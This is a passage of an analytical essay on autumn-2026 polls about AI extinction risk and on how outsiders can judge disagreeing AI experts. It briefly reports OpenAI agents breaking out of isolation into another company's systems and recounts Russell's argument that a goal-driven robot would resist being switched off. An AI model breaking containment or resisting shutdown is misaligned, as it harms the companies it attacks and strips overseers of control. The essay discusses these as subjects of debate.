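The events of September 2026 look like a natural experiment on these theories. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. Early in September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger then put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace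 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax".

Pollsters responded quickly, with three polls in September. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September and found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). An Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults for Reuters, completed on 20 September, found that 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 69% had followed the news that the companies themselves wanted a slowdown. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.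 Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* says that poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September.

The September polls do not show that the warnings frightened the country. Measuring a change requires asking the same question in the same way before and after, and answers to the questions that pollsters had asked before September changed very little. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. But the September poll has a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the rise could easily be noise.

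Opinion had already soured by March, when Quinnipiac's figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Trend tables from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. In a Gallup (2026) web survey that ended on 11 May, 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year before.

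The same is true of the pace of development. In October, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. That sounds like an answer to Amodei's essay. But Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) has 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question in early May. (Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% took it, so even these figures aren't strictly comparable.)

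In *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), YouGov concluded from a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September that worry was growing fast. Views of extinction may have changed more than views of everyday harm. Someone who has just read about rogue agents could well become more afraid of an AI takeover without expecting anything different from the chatbot they use at work.

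The clearest change may be the widening gap between the parties. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October survey, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about half of Republicans did. Different pollsters asked the two questions, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a gap that grew from 5 points to about 25. The change fits the amplification theory, in which people hear the same news from different stations. Democrats heard company leaders ask for restraint while a president most of them dislike refused it, and Republicans heard their own president call the danger a hoax. The change also resembles the result of Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, in which the opinions of people with different values diverged after they read the same text.

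A poll's publication date can also mislead readers about when people answered it. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported on 20 October that AI "harming the political process" had become the third greatest fear in Chapman University's yearly survey, but Chapman had collected the answers in the spring.

It is too early to know whether any September effect will last. Max Roser of Our World in Data compared five recent American surveys in mid-November, but the newest had ended on 13 October. Russian Field and the website Naked Science ran a later poll, questioning 1,800 adults in Russia online from 3 to 6 November. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reported that 59% considered fears of losing control of AI definitely or probably justified, with the figure rising from 49% among adults under 30 to 68% among those over 60. In the United States, younger adults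 are more worried than older ones. The technology is much the same in both countries, so the difference probably has more to do with what each generation reads and hears, or with what it stands to lose.

### The same fear under different wordings

The headline poll figures for extinction range from 27% to 73%. The lowest comes from a poll for the magazine The Argument. Jain (2026) presented it in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, before the September warnings. An October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found 33%, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

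| Poll (2026) | Answers counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Politico/Public First | "Significant" risk or "almost certain" only | 37% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
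| Quinnipiac | Very concerned only | 38% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | "High risk" of human extinction | 33% |

Most of the disagreement between the polls disappears when the milder answers are excluded, leaving 37%, 38% and 33% in the three autumn polls. The high headline figures come from adding people who chose "moderate" or "somewhat", the natural answers for someone who has no firm view but doesn't want to dismiss the matter. The gap between The Argument's 27% and the autumn figures is not good evidence of a rise, because that poll covered only registered voters and asked what was likely, which is a stricter test than a high risk.

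Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who puts the chance at 1% could honestly answer "very concerned", since 1% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the result to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk. That is right if any chance above zero counts as a risk, but Huang could nearly agree that there is a risk in that sense.

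The answer options in a poll affect its results as much as the question does. Public First offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. About half of Americans therefore choose a pause when they have no middle option, but many of them would apparently choose a slowdown if it were offered.

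Offering a middle option also changes how many people appear enthusiastic about AI. In Pew's June survey, 9% were more excited than concerned about AI, 52% were more concerned, and 37% chose the answer in between. ABC's pollsters made people choose between good and bad for society, and 42% said good. Roser's main conclusion still holds, because negative answers outnumbered positive ones in each of his five surveys.

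He left out polls that use online panels anyone can join, because their results can be very biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found only 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel. That is a reason to be careful with the 17% who told Public First online that it was "almost certain" AI would destroy humanity. The broader figure of 37% looks more reliable, since it is close to what Quinnipiac and ABC found with random samples.

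Quinnipiac's 3.5-point margin of error describes how closely the opinions of 1,202 people match those of all American adults, not how well those adults can judge a system that nobody has built. Most of them learned about the danger from the same few incidents and company leaders, so their answers are closer to the copied opinions in the cascade than to a thousand independent observations. A government can still learn from these polls what the public would accept. For instance, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Because the question mentioned a drawback, this is stronger evidence of support than if it had mentioned none.

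Public opinion can also change the risk itself. The philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises forecasts in which people gradually lose control to AI and never resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could instead prevent the outcome people fear. If frightened voters obtain strict controls and no catastrophe follows, nobody will be able to tell whether the controls prevented one or the danger never existed.

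### Distrusting the companies and sharing their alarm

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival, which several of those leaders had warned was at risk. The two groups must largely overlap, because at least 47% of Americans (74 + 73 − 100) belong to both.

People can distrust someone's intentions and still believe a particular statement he makes. Most people would doubt a car dealer who praised his cars but believe him if he said the brakes were faulty, because the admission would cost him a sale. In the Politico poll, about half of the respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products look powerful.

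How much a warning from company leaders should count depends on how likely they would be to issue it as marketing even if there were no danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that leaders would speak out with probability 60% if it were real and 20% if it were not. Hearing the warning triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the person's estimate to 25%. If marketing would lead leaders to issue the same warning half the time even when there was no danger, the odds would grow only by a factor of 1.2, and the estimate would rise to just below 12%.

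Many people's alarm about AI may not come from company leaders at all. Distrust of those leaders can itself be a reason for fear, because a dangerous technology is worse in the hands of people who might cut corners. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone in the larger group can think Amodei is exaggerating the risk of AI acting on its own and still want a regulator to watch his company.

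### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

Critics of the extinction warnings often say that the warnings distract from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions or lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three experiments published in 2025. They randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The participants then rated how much various risks concerned them.

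Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Because the experiments assigned headlines at random, they can show cause and effect, unlike the September polls. They also make it plausible that fear of extinction really rose that month while answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life stayed flat.

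The ABC poll shows a similar order of concerns after weeks of extinction headlines. In it, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would cause extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern shortly after respondents read a few headlines, and a respondent can be "very concerned" about every item on a list. But newspapers have limited space and legislatures can pass only so many laws in a session, so the extinction debate could still crowd out other AI problems in the press and in legislatures, even if voters stay as worried about those problems as before. To find out, researchers would have to track what editors and legislators spend their time on.

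Voters showed little sign of treating extinction from AI as a priority. In the poll Jain presented, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Some of them probably meant "likely" loosely, and others may think that no politician can do anything about it. In an October ABC poll, 49% of Americans said they trusted neither party to handle AI.

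## How an outsider can choose between experts, and when to defer at all

Three computer scientists shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in their field, for the neural-network research behind today's AI. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now warn that AI could drive humanity extinct. The third, Yann LeCun, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the threat was "complete B.S." An outsider cannot tell from their technical papers who is right, and comparing their qualifications does not help when all three won the same prize.

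Most philosophers who study testimony think it is a mistake for an outsider to trust none of the experts and think the question through alone. They disagree about what the outsider should do instead.

### Why trusting experts can be rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car needs its carburettor rebuilt, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could check any one of them with enough talent and time, but he could never check them all.

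He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose Anna has evidence for a claim and Ben does not. If Ben has good reason to think Anna has done the necessary research, he has good reason to believe the claim, even if he could not follow her evidence. His reason is about Anna and adds nothing to the case for the claim. If this kind of belief were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

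Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years between them collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

But somebody on that team had looked at the photographs. Hardwig insists that a chain of trust must end with a person who has the evidence, and he expects experts to be more accurate than laypeople only where long study helps to answer the question. Hinton's account of how neural networks learn meets both conditions, but it is doubtful that his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction does, because it rests on arguments and on experiments with weaker systems. Someone who adopts that estimate is relying on Hinton's judgment, and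 Hinton himself calls the figure a guess.

Hardwig offers little guidance when experts disagree. He thinks that unless laypeople can rank the experts, they must suspend belief or choose on a basis they admit is not rational. But laypeople who suspend belief are still making a decision. For example, a legislator who waits for LeCun and Hinton to agree has chosen not to regulate in the meantime.

### Judging experts by how they argue

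In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) is more hopeful about ranking rival experts. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice usually cannot judge the arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only an expert can tell whether they are true. But a novice can watch whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one answers them all and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman treats this as only an indication, and he trusts quick, smooth answers even less, since a good debater can produce them without knowing much.

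The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses a similar test in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She imagines someone who denies evolution and claims that there are no fossils between one species and the next. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can still notice that the denier has not answered the palaeontologist.

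Both LeCun and his opponents pass this test. In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that humans owe their drive to dominate to evolution, and that intelligent machines need not have one. In the discussion that followed on Facebook, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. He argued that the robot would prevent people from switching it off if it could, even without any wish for power or survival, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Bengio asked LeCun what he thought of this argument. LeCun answered that only a very stupid designer would leave out safeguards, that engineers could add new constraints when a system misbehaved, and that a second machine built to stop the first would win.

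Both sides had an answer, so a novice will learn more from the content of the exchange than from counting replies. Russell's example needs no mathematics to follow, and LeCun's reply depends largely on whether companies will install safeguards that work, and in time. People who have never trained a neural network know something about how companies behave when they are in a hurry. The July break-in at Hugging Face is also relevant, because OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated and the isolation failed. LeCun could reply that engineers learn from such failures, as they did with aircraft, but that holds only as long as the failures are survivable.

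*Scientific American* readers could also look for what each side concedes. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, an essay by a doctoral student who studies how likely such risks are, recommends this as a way to make progress without judging the whole dispute. The student found that many sceptics accept a good deal of what the worried side claims, and counted this as fairly strong evidence for the claims they accept. LeCun, for instance, expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually. An outsider can therefore give that step more credit than if Hinton alone had asserted it, and concentrate on whether people will keep control. (The concession is worth less than it looks, since LeCun is himself trying to build such machines and could hardly call them impossible.)

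### Counting heads, prizes and past successes

Two of the three prizewinners are worried and one is not, but Goldman would not settle the question by majority. He argues that another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. A guru's followers would agree with the guru either way, so their number proves nothing. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general, though he accepts that following the larger group is often a bad idea.

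Credentials do not separate the three men either. Anderson ranks people from laypeople, through scientists in other fields and active researchers, up to the leaders of the field and the winners of its major prizes. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all in the top group. Her ranking is better at excluding people. It would give little weight to a celebrity or to a physicist who has never worked on AI, which could help reporters decide whom to quote. The Reuters Institute (2026) includes her criteria in a paper for journalists on whom to trust.

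Anderson developed them for questions like climate change, on which the great majority of researchers agree. She claims that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily find this out. Even there she may be too optimistic. She suggests reading surveys of experts and reviews of the published literature, but it takes some training to see whether a survey asked a loaded question or a review left out much of the field. A reader who does all this correctly for AI extinction will find no consensus, and when there is none, Anderson, like Hardwig, advises laypeople to suspend judgment.

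Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Novices can therefore recognise an astronomer's expertise if the astronomer gets many such predictions right.

Checking predictions against outcomes works badly for extinction. If Hinton's prediction comes true, nobody will be left to check it. If humanity is still here in 30 years, that won't prove him wrong, because he considers survival much more likely than extinction. Outsiders have to judge him by his record on other questions, where the three men share their greatest success. They all kept working on neural networks through years when most of their colleagues had abandoned the approach.

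Their individual predictions have been less impressive. In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years, and hospitals still employ them. In January 2022, LeCun said that no system trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Two remembered mistakes, one overestimating AI and one underestimating it, don't show how accurate either man's predictions usually are. Neither prediction was about whether people can control a system more capable than themselves.

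### Which field the question belongs to

Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later told the public that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, which medical trials did not confirm. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses Pauling as an example of what he calls "epistemic trespassing", in which someone competent in one field judges a question in another without that field's evidence or skills. Ballantyne also points out that many questions belong to several fields, so almost anyone who answers them is trespassing in at least one.

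The risk from AI is a question of this kind.

| Part of the question | Who knows most about it | What they may be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI match people at research and planning? | Machine-learning researchers | They know current methods best and disagree about future ones |
| Could people contain a system that resisted them? | Computer-security specialists | Their experience is mostly of human attackers |
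| How fast will companies and armies hand over decisions? | Economists and historians of technology | Earlier technologies could not pursue goals of their own |
| How likely is all of this together? | Forecasters | Their records come from questions with answers within a few years |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are experts on the first row and well informed, but not experts, on the other three. An outsider who defers to Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% because he won a Nobel Prize is treating him as an expert on all four. LeCun's confidence has the same weakness, because it depends partly on whether a company under pressure from competitors will install a safeguard, which is outside his expertise in neural networks.

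A specialist who could show that one necessary step in a catastrophe scenario was impossible could reject the whole scenario without leaving their own field, whereas someone who endorses it has to judge every step. LeCun has long argued that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, but this does not rule out the danger, because he expects other methods to get there. If he is right about language models, the danger is postponed and takes a different form. To reassure people about AI risk in general, critics would also have to rule out every other route to catastrophe, which raises questions outside their field.

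Ballantyne recommends modesty and cooperation between fields. In practice, an outsider would ask different people about different parts of the question, such as a security specialist about containment and an economist about the speed of adoption. But somebody still has to combine the answers, and no profession has a record of doing this for an unprecedented catastrophe.

One dispute in bioethics is about whether the public should help decide who counts as an expert. Giubilini and colleagues argued in 2025 that professional training and certification are not enough in matters that affect the public's interests. Watson replies in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped for this role. For AI, it seems best to treat acceptable risk and expertise as separate questions. The public has a strong claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, but its trust in LeCun or Hinton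 is not evidence about which of them understands the risk.

### Warnings and reassurance from people with something to sell

Outsiders can often find out who pays an expert, even when they understand nothing else about the dispute. To show that funding matters, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap does not prove that anyone distorted the results, because the companies may have funded mainly studies of promising drugs. But a doctor could expect few company-funded reports to be unfavourable, and should have read those few closely.

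LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its models openly and stood to lose from rules against doing so. He then left to start his own AI company. Huang's company sells chips to the whole industry. Hinton gave up a job at Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. On this evidence, the experts who warn about AI look more trustworthy than those who offer reassurance.

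Some of the people who warn about AI also have interests at stake. Bengio runs a non-profit organisation, LawZero, whose donors include people worried about AI catastrophe. Researchers who work on AI safety would lose their purpose, and often their salaries, if the danger turned out to be imaginary. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* adds that most of them chose the field because they were already worried. But people who think AI is too dangerous to build are unlikely to spend their careers building it, so the machine-learning profession is self-selected too. Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field worse than an individual's financial interest, because outsiders can hardly detect it and the other experts they might consult share it.

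Warnings from AI companies are the hardest to classify, because they may double as marketing. How much weight a warning deserves depends largely on how much money it could cost the company. A general statement about extinction costs almost nothing. A call for everyone to slow down, like Dario Amodei's in September 2026, would cost Anthropic some revenue, but if every company complied, it would also protect Anthropic from being overtaken. Licensing rules may suit large companies with legal departments better than their small competitors. LeCun, whose employer, Meta, was itself a large company, made that accusation in October 2023, when he wrote that Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were lobbying to control the industry through regulation. A company that admits to a specific failure of its own safeguards gives its customers a reason to leave, so the admission is better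 evidence than an essay. OpenAI's account of the July break-in was such an admission, although the victim could have made the incident public anyway.

Even when someone sacrifices a great deal to give a warning, the sacrifice shows only that they mean it. The Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 gave up a job, which is good evidence that he was frightened but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people have given up more than a job for false beliefs.

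Hardwig noticed that accusations of bias matter more to laypeople than to specialists. Specialists can test a biased colleague's argument and find the mistake, but laypeople have to take the argument on trust, so the speaker's motive is often all they can examine. A voter can reasonably discount Huang because of what he sells. But if the voter discounts everyone who has an interest and finds hardly anyone left, it would be a mistake to conclude that there is no danger. Discounting the testimony for a claim can leave it unsupported, but doesn't show that it is false.

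### When it takes an expert to recognise one

Some of these difficulties may be impossible to avoid. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a field in which a person needs expertise to judge who has it. Such a field has no test of expertise that an outsider could apply, and no connection to another field that has one. Plumbing is not an island, because anyone can see whether the tap still drips. Nguyen suggests that morality and art may be cognitive islands.

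Forecasting AI catastrophe meets the first condition, since nobody can point to catastrophes that one expert foresaw and another missed. Whether it meets the second is less clear. Machine learning has an excellent public test, which is whether the systems work, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all passed it. If skill at building AI systems carries over to predicting what much more capable ones will do, AI risk is connected to a field where expertise can be tested. If the skill does not carry over, their prizes are about as relevant as Pauling's. Experts disagree about whether it does, and safety researchers who have never built a leading system have an obvious reason to say no.

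Nguyen worries that people on an island can fall into what he calls a runaway echo chamber, though he does not conclude that they should give up looking for experts. In this trap, people with poor judgment choose advisers whose judgment is poor in the same way, learn from them, and become more confident and worse at choosing. Someone who finds science-fiction scenarios compelling may pick the experts who describe them most vividly, while someone who finds all such talk embarrassing may pick those who laugh at it. After a few years of reading, both can defend their choice with arguments they learned from those experts.

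An outsider can partly protect themselves by giving extra weight to experts who disagree with their own friends. The doctoral student says that agreement between two people from the same institute would hardly change their estimate, but that a person with clear expertise who had studied the other side's arguments and disagreed with close associates would change it considerably. LeCun and Bengio both meet part of this standard, because each disagrees with old colleagues about a technology they developed together. An outsider would also want to know whether each has understood the other's best arguments. The student is pessimistic about this, having read many critics who plainly had not considered what they were attacking.

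### Whether to defer at all

The British doctor Gregory Lewis thinks people should defer far more than they do. He made the case in a 2017 post, *In defence of epistemic modesty*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. Suppose two people are equally intelligent and well informed but reach different answers. A stranger who had to bet on one of them would have no reason to prefer either. Lewis argues that the two people are in the same position as the stranger, because an answer is not more likely to be right just because it is your own. If one of them knows more, the other should move most of the way towards that person's answer. He concludes that people should believe what an idealised consensus of the relevant experts would believe, even when their own reasoning leads them to a different answer.

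This position is strong on questions where experts have a good record and mostly agree. A patient who overrules an oncologist after a weekend of reading is much more likely to be wrong than right, however convincing the reading was. On AI, the position is a useful correction for anyone who feels certain after reading one persuasive essay on either side.

But there is no consensus on AI extinction to defer to. Someone who follows Lewis has to construct one by deciding how much weight to give machine-learning researchers compared with forecasters, economists and specialists in AI safety, and that decision largely determines the answer. Deferring therefore still requires a personal judgment, but about the experts instead of the risk. This is an improvement only if outsiders judge experts better than they judge arguments. They probably do in medicine, but in AI, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun do almost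 equally well on the tests that Goldman and Anderson propose.

The doctoral student's own estimates show that modesty can settle very little. After years of weighing experts against each other, the student put the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years between 5% and 95%, and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 20,000, and multiplying the highest gives about 90%. This range is honest, but a government could use it to justify almost any policy.

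Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected modesty altogether in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also published in 2017. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for more than twenty years, argues that people can often work out in advance where experts and institutions will go wrong by looking at what those institutions reward. He does not claim that amateurs usually beat experts. An amateur should not expect to know better than the stock market where a share price will be next week, because anyone who did could profit by trading, and the trading would correct the price. Nothing similar corrects a central bank such as the Bank of Japan, his example, whose policy he thought far too tight in the years before 2013. Its officials did not lose money if they were wrong, and a critic who was right had no way to profit.

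He thinks that what happened after the bank changed course in 2013 vindicated him. That is disputable, since inflation stayed below the bank's target for most of the following decade and economists still argue about how much the new policy achieved. He had also sided with economists who criticised the bank, so his success, if it was one, lay in choosing between experts rather than overruling them on his own.

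His argument has obvious force for AI. A company that builds a dangerous system first collects the profits, while everyone would share the catastrophe, so it is predictable that companies will take too little care. And nobody can correct the experts by betting against them, because a bet on extinction never pays out. The history of neural networks is on his side as well. Around the year 2000, a modest outsider would have accepted the majority view in AI that they were a dead end, and would have been wrong. (This example flatters the stubborn, however, since people remember the rejected ideas that succeeded and forget the many that deserved rejection.)

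The same reasoning applies to people who warn about AI. Donors who fear AI pay for research into its dangers, audiences share frightening essays, and a researcher who concludes that the danger is small may lose both funding and readers. No market corrects that community's errors either. Yudkowsky's method can show that an institution has poor incentives, but a company with poor incentives is not necessarily building something that could kill everyone. Showing that it is requires an argument about the technology itself, and no market would reveal a hidden flaw in that argument.

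### Following the argument and then discounting it

Many people who take AI risk seriously work through the arguments, arrive at their own probability, and then adjust it towards the views of people who disagree. This compromise means they do not have to ignore an argument that seems sound to them, but still allow for the possibility that cleverer people have seen a flaw in it.

The size of the adjustment is arbitrary, and even its arithmetic is open to choice. Suppose that someone's own reasoning gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that sceptics she respects say 0.1%. If she gives both views equal weight and takes the ordinary average, she gets 10%. She could also average the odds by multiplying them and taking the square root. Odds of 0.25 (for 20%) and 0.001 (for 0.1%) then give

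√(0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.016,

or a chance of about 1.6%. The two methods differ by a factor of six, although she has deferred "halfway" in each case. On questions that resolve quickly, forecasters can find out which method works better. For extinction, she has to assume that what works on elections and product launches also works here.

The compromise also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If speakers know that listeners will discount what they hear, someone who puts the risk at 20% and wants the public to agree has a motive to announce 50%. A sceptic has the same motive to say zero instead of 1%. Listeners who suspect this will discount more heavily, and the stated numbers will become less and less informative about what anyone believes.

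Deference can also feed an information cascade, since someone who consults ten people who have all moved towards Hinton's figure will count his opinion many times over. Lewis suggests keeping two numbers separate, the one a person would give based only on their own assessment of the arguments and the one they would give after taking everyone else's views into account. They should act on the second, but other people need to hear the first. Researchers who survey experts rarely ask which of the two a respondent has given.

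## What agreement among experts shows

In December 2024 the research project AI Impacts asked people who publish at leading AI conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Of the 1,489 who answered, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. An outsider who would not change her mind because of one researcher's opinion may feel that she should when about 760 agree, but whether she is right depends on how they came to agree.

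### When many opinions are better than one

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made the classic case for trusting a majority in 1785. Suppose that the members of a jury vote on a question with two possible answers, that each is right with probability *p*, and that one juror's mistake makes another's no more likely. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. With *p* = 0.6 and three jurors, the majority is right with probability

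0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

and with 101 jurors it is right about 98% of the time.

The Condorcet jury theorem also implies that when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, enlarging the jury makes its majority more likely to be wrong. If *p*, the probability that a juror is right, is 0.4 because training misleads people on the question, the majority of a 101-person jury is wrong 98% of the time. For AI extinction, nobody knows whether *p* is above or below one half, because nobody has a list of similar questions with known answers.

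An expert's endorsement of a claim multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that she would endorse it if it were true divided by the probability that she would endorse it if it were false. An expert who would endorse a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time doubles the odds. In Goldman's example of a guru whose followers would agree with him whether or not he was right, each follower has a ratio of 1, so the agreement of even a thousand followers leaves the odds unchanged.

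Most experts are somewhere in between. Suppose a researcher took up AI safety because she already feared AI. She might have a 95% chance of calling it dangerous if it is and an 85% chance if it isn't, a ratio of about 1.12. It would take seven people like her to provide as much evidence as the expert in the last example. If she said AI was safe, however, her statement would be more informative, because on the same numbers it would divide the odds of danger by three. It would also be informative if an enthusiast who joined an AI company to build the technology now said it frightened him.

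Researchers in surveys usually give numbers rather than votes, and for numbers there is a formula. Suppose that *n* experts each make an estimate whose error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The average of *m* fully independent experts would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

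*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the errors of *n* experts have a correlation of *r* with one another, the group is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 experts are equivalent to about five independent ones. A million would also be equivalent to about five, because the formula can never exceed 1/*r*. Asking people who make different mistakes helps much more. If 500 of the thousand came from one community and 500 from another, with a correlation of 0.2 within each and none between them, each half would be equivalent to about five independent experts and the whole group to about ten.

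Agreement alone does not show how strongly experts' errors are correlated, because experts also agree when they are all right. Astronomers, for example, all give the same date for the next eclipse. Nobody can measure the correlation between errors, *r*, for forecasts of extinction, and the value of 0.2 is only an illustration. On AI questions with known answers, however, the errors have tended to go in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, superforecasters and the public had all underestimated it.

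### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024, according to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. People still quote the 2023 survey, which its organisers describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question concerned the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among 1,321 researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

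The mean is so much higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. Half of the answers were 5% or lower, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. A writer who wants the profession to sound calm can quote the 5%, and one who wants it to sound alarmed can quote the 16%, without either of them misreporting anything. (IFLScience managed to misreport it anyway, by calling the 5% a mean.)

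The organisers also asked the question in other ways. AI Impacts' *FAQ* counts four versions, three with a median of 5% and one with 10%, and calls the finding robust. But the version with the higher median asked about a narrower event, extinction or disempowerment because people could not control advanced AI. That event cannot be more likely than the broader one, which includes it. Different researchers answered the two versions, so chance may explain part of the difference, but people also tend to find an outcome more likely when the question mentions a cause. Another version covered only the next 100 years, and its median was 5%, the same as with no time limit. Either researchers think the catastrophe will come within a century if it comes at all, or many of them write 5% for anything that seems unlikely and serious.

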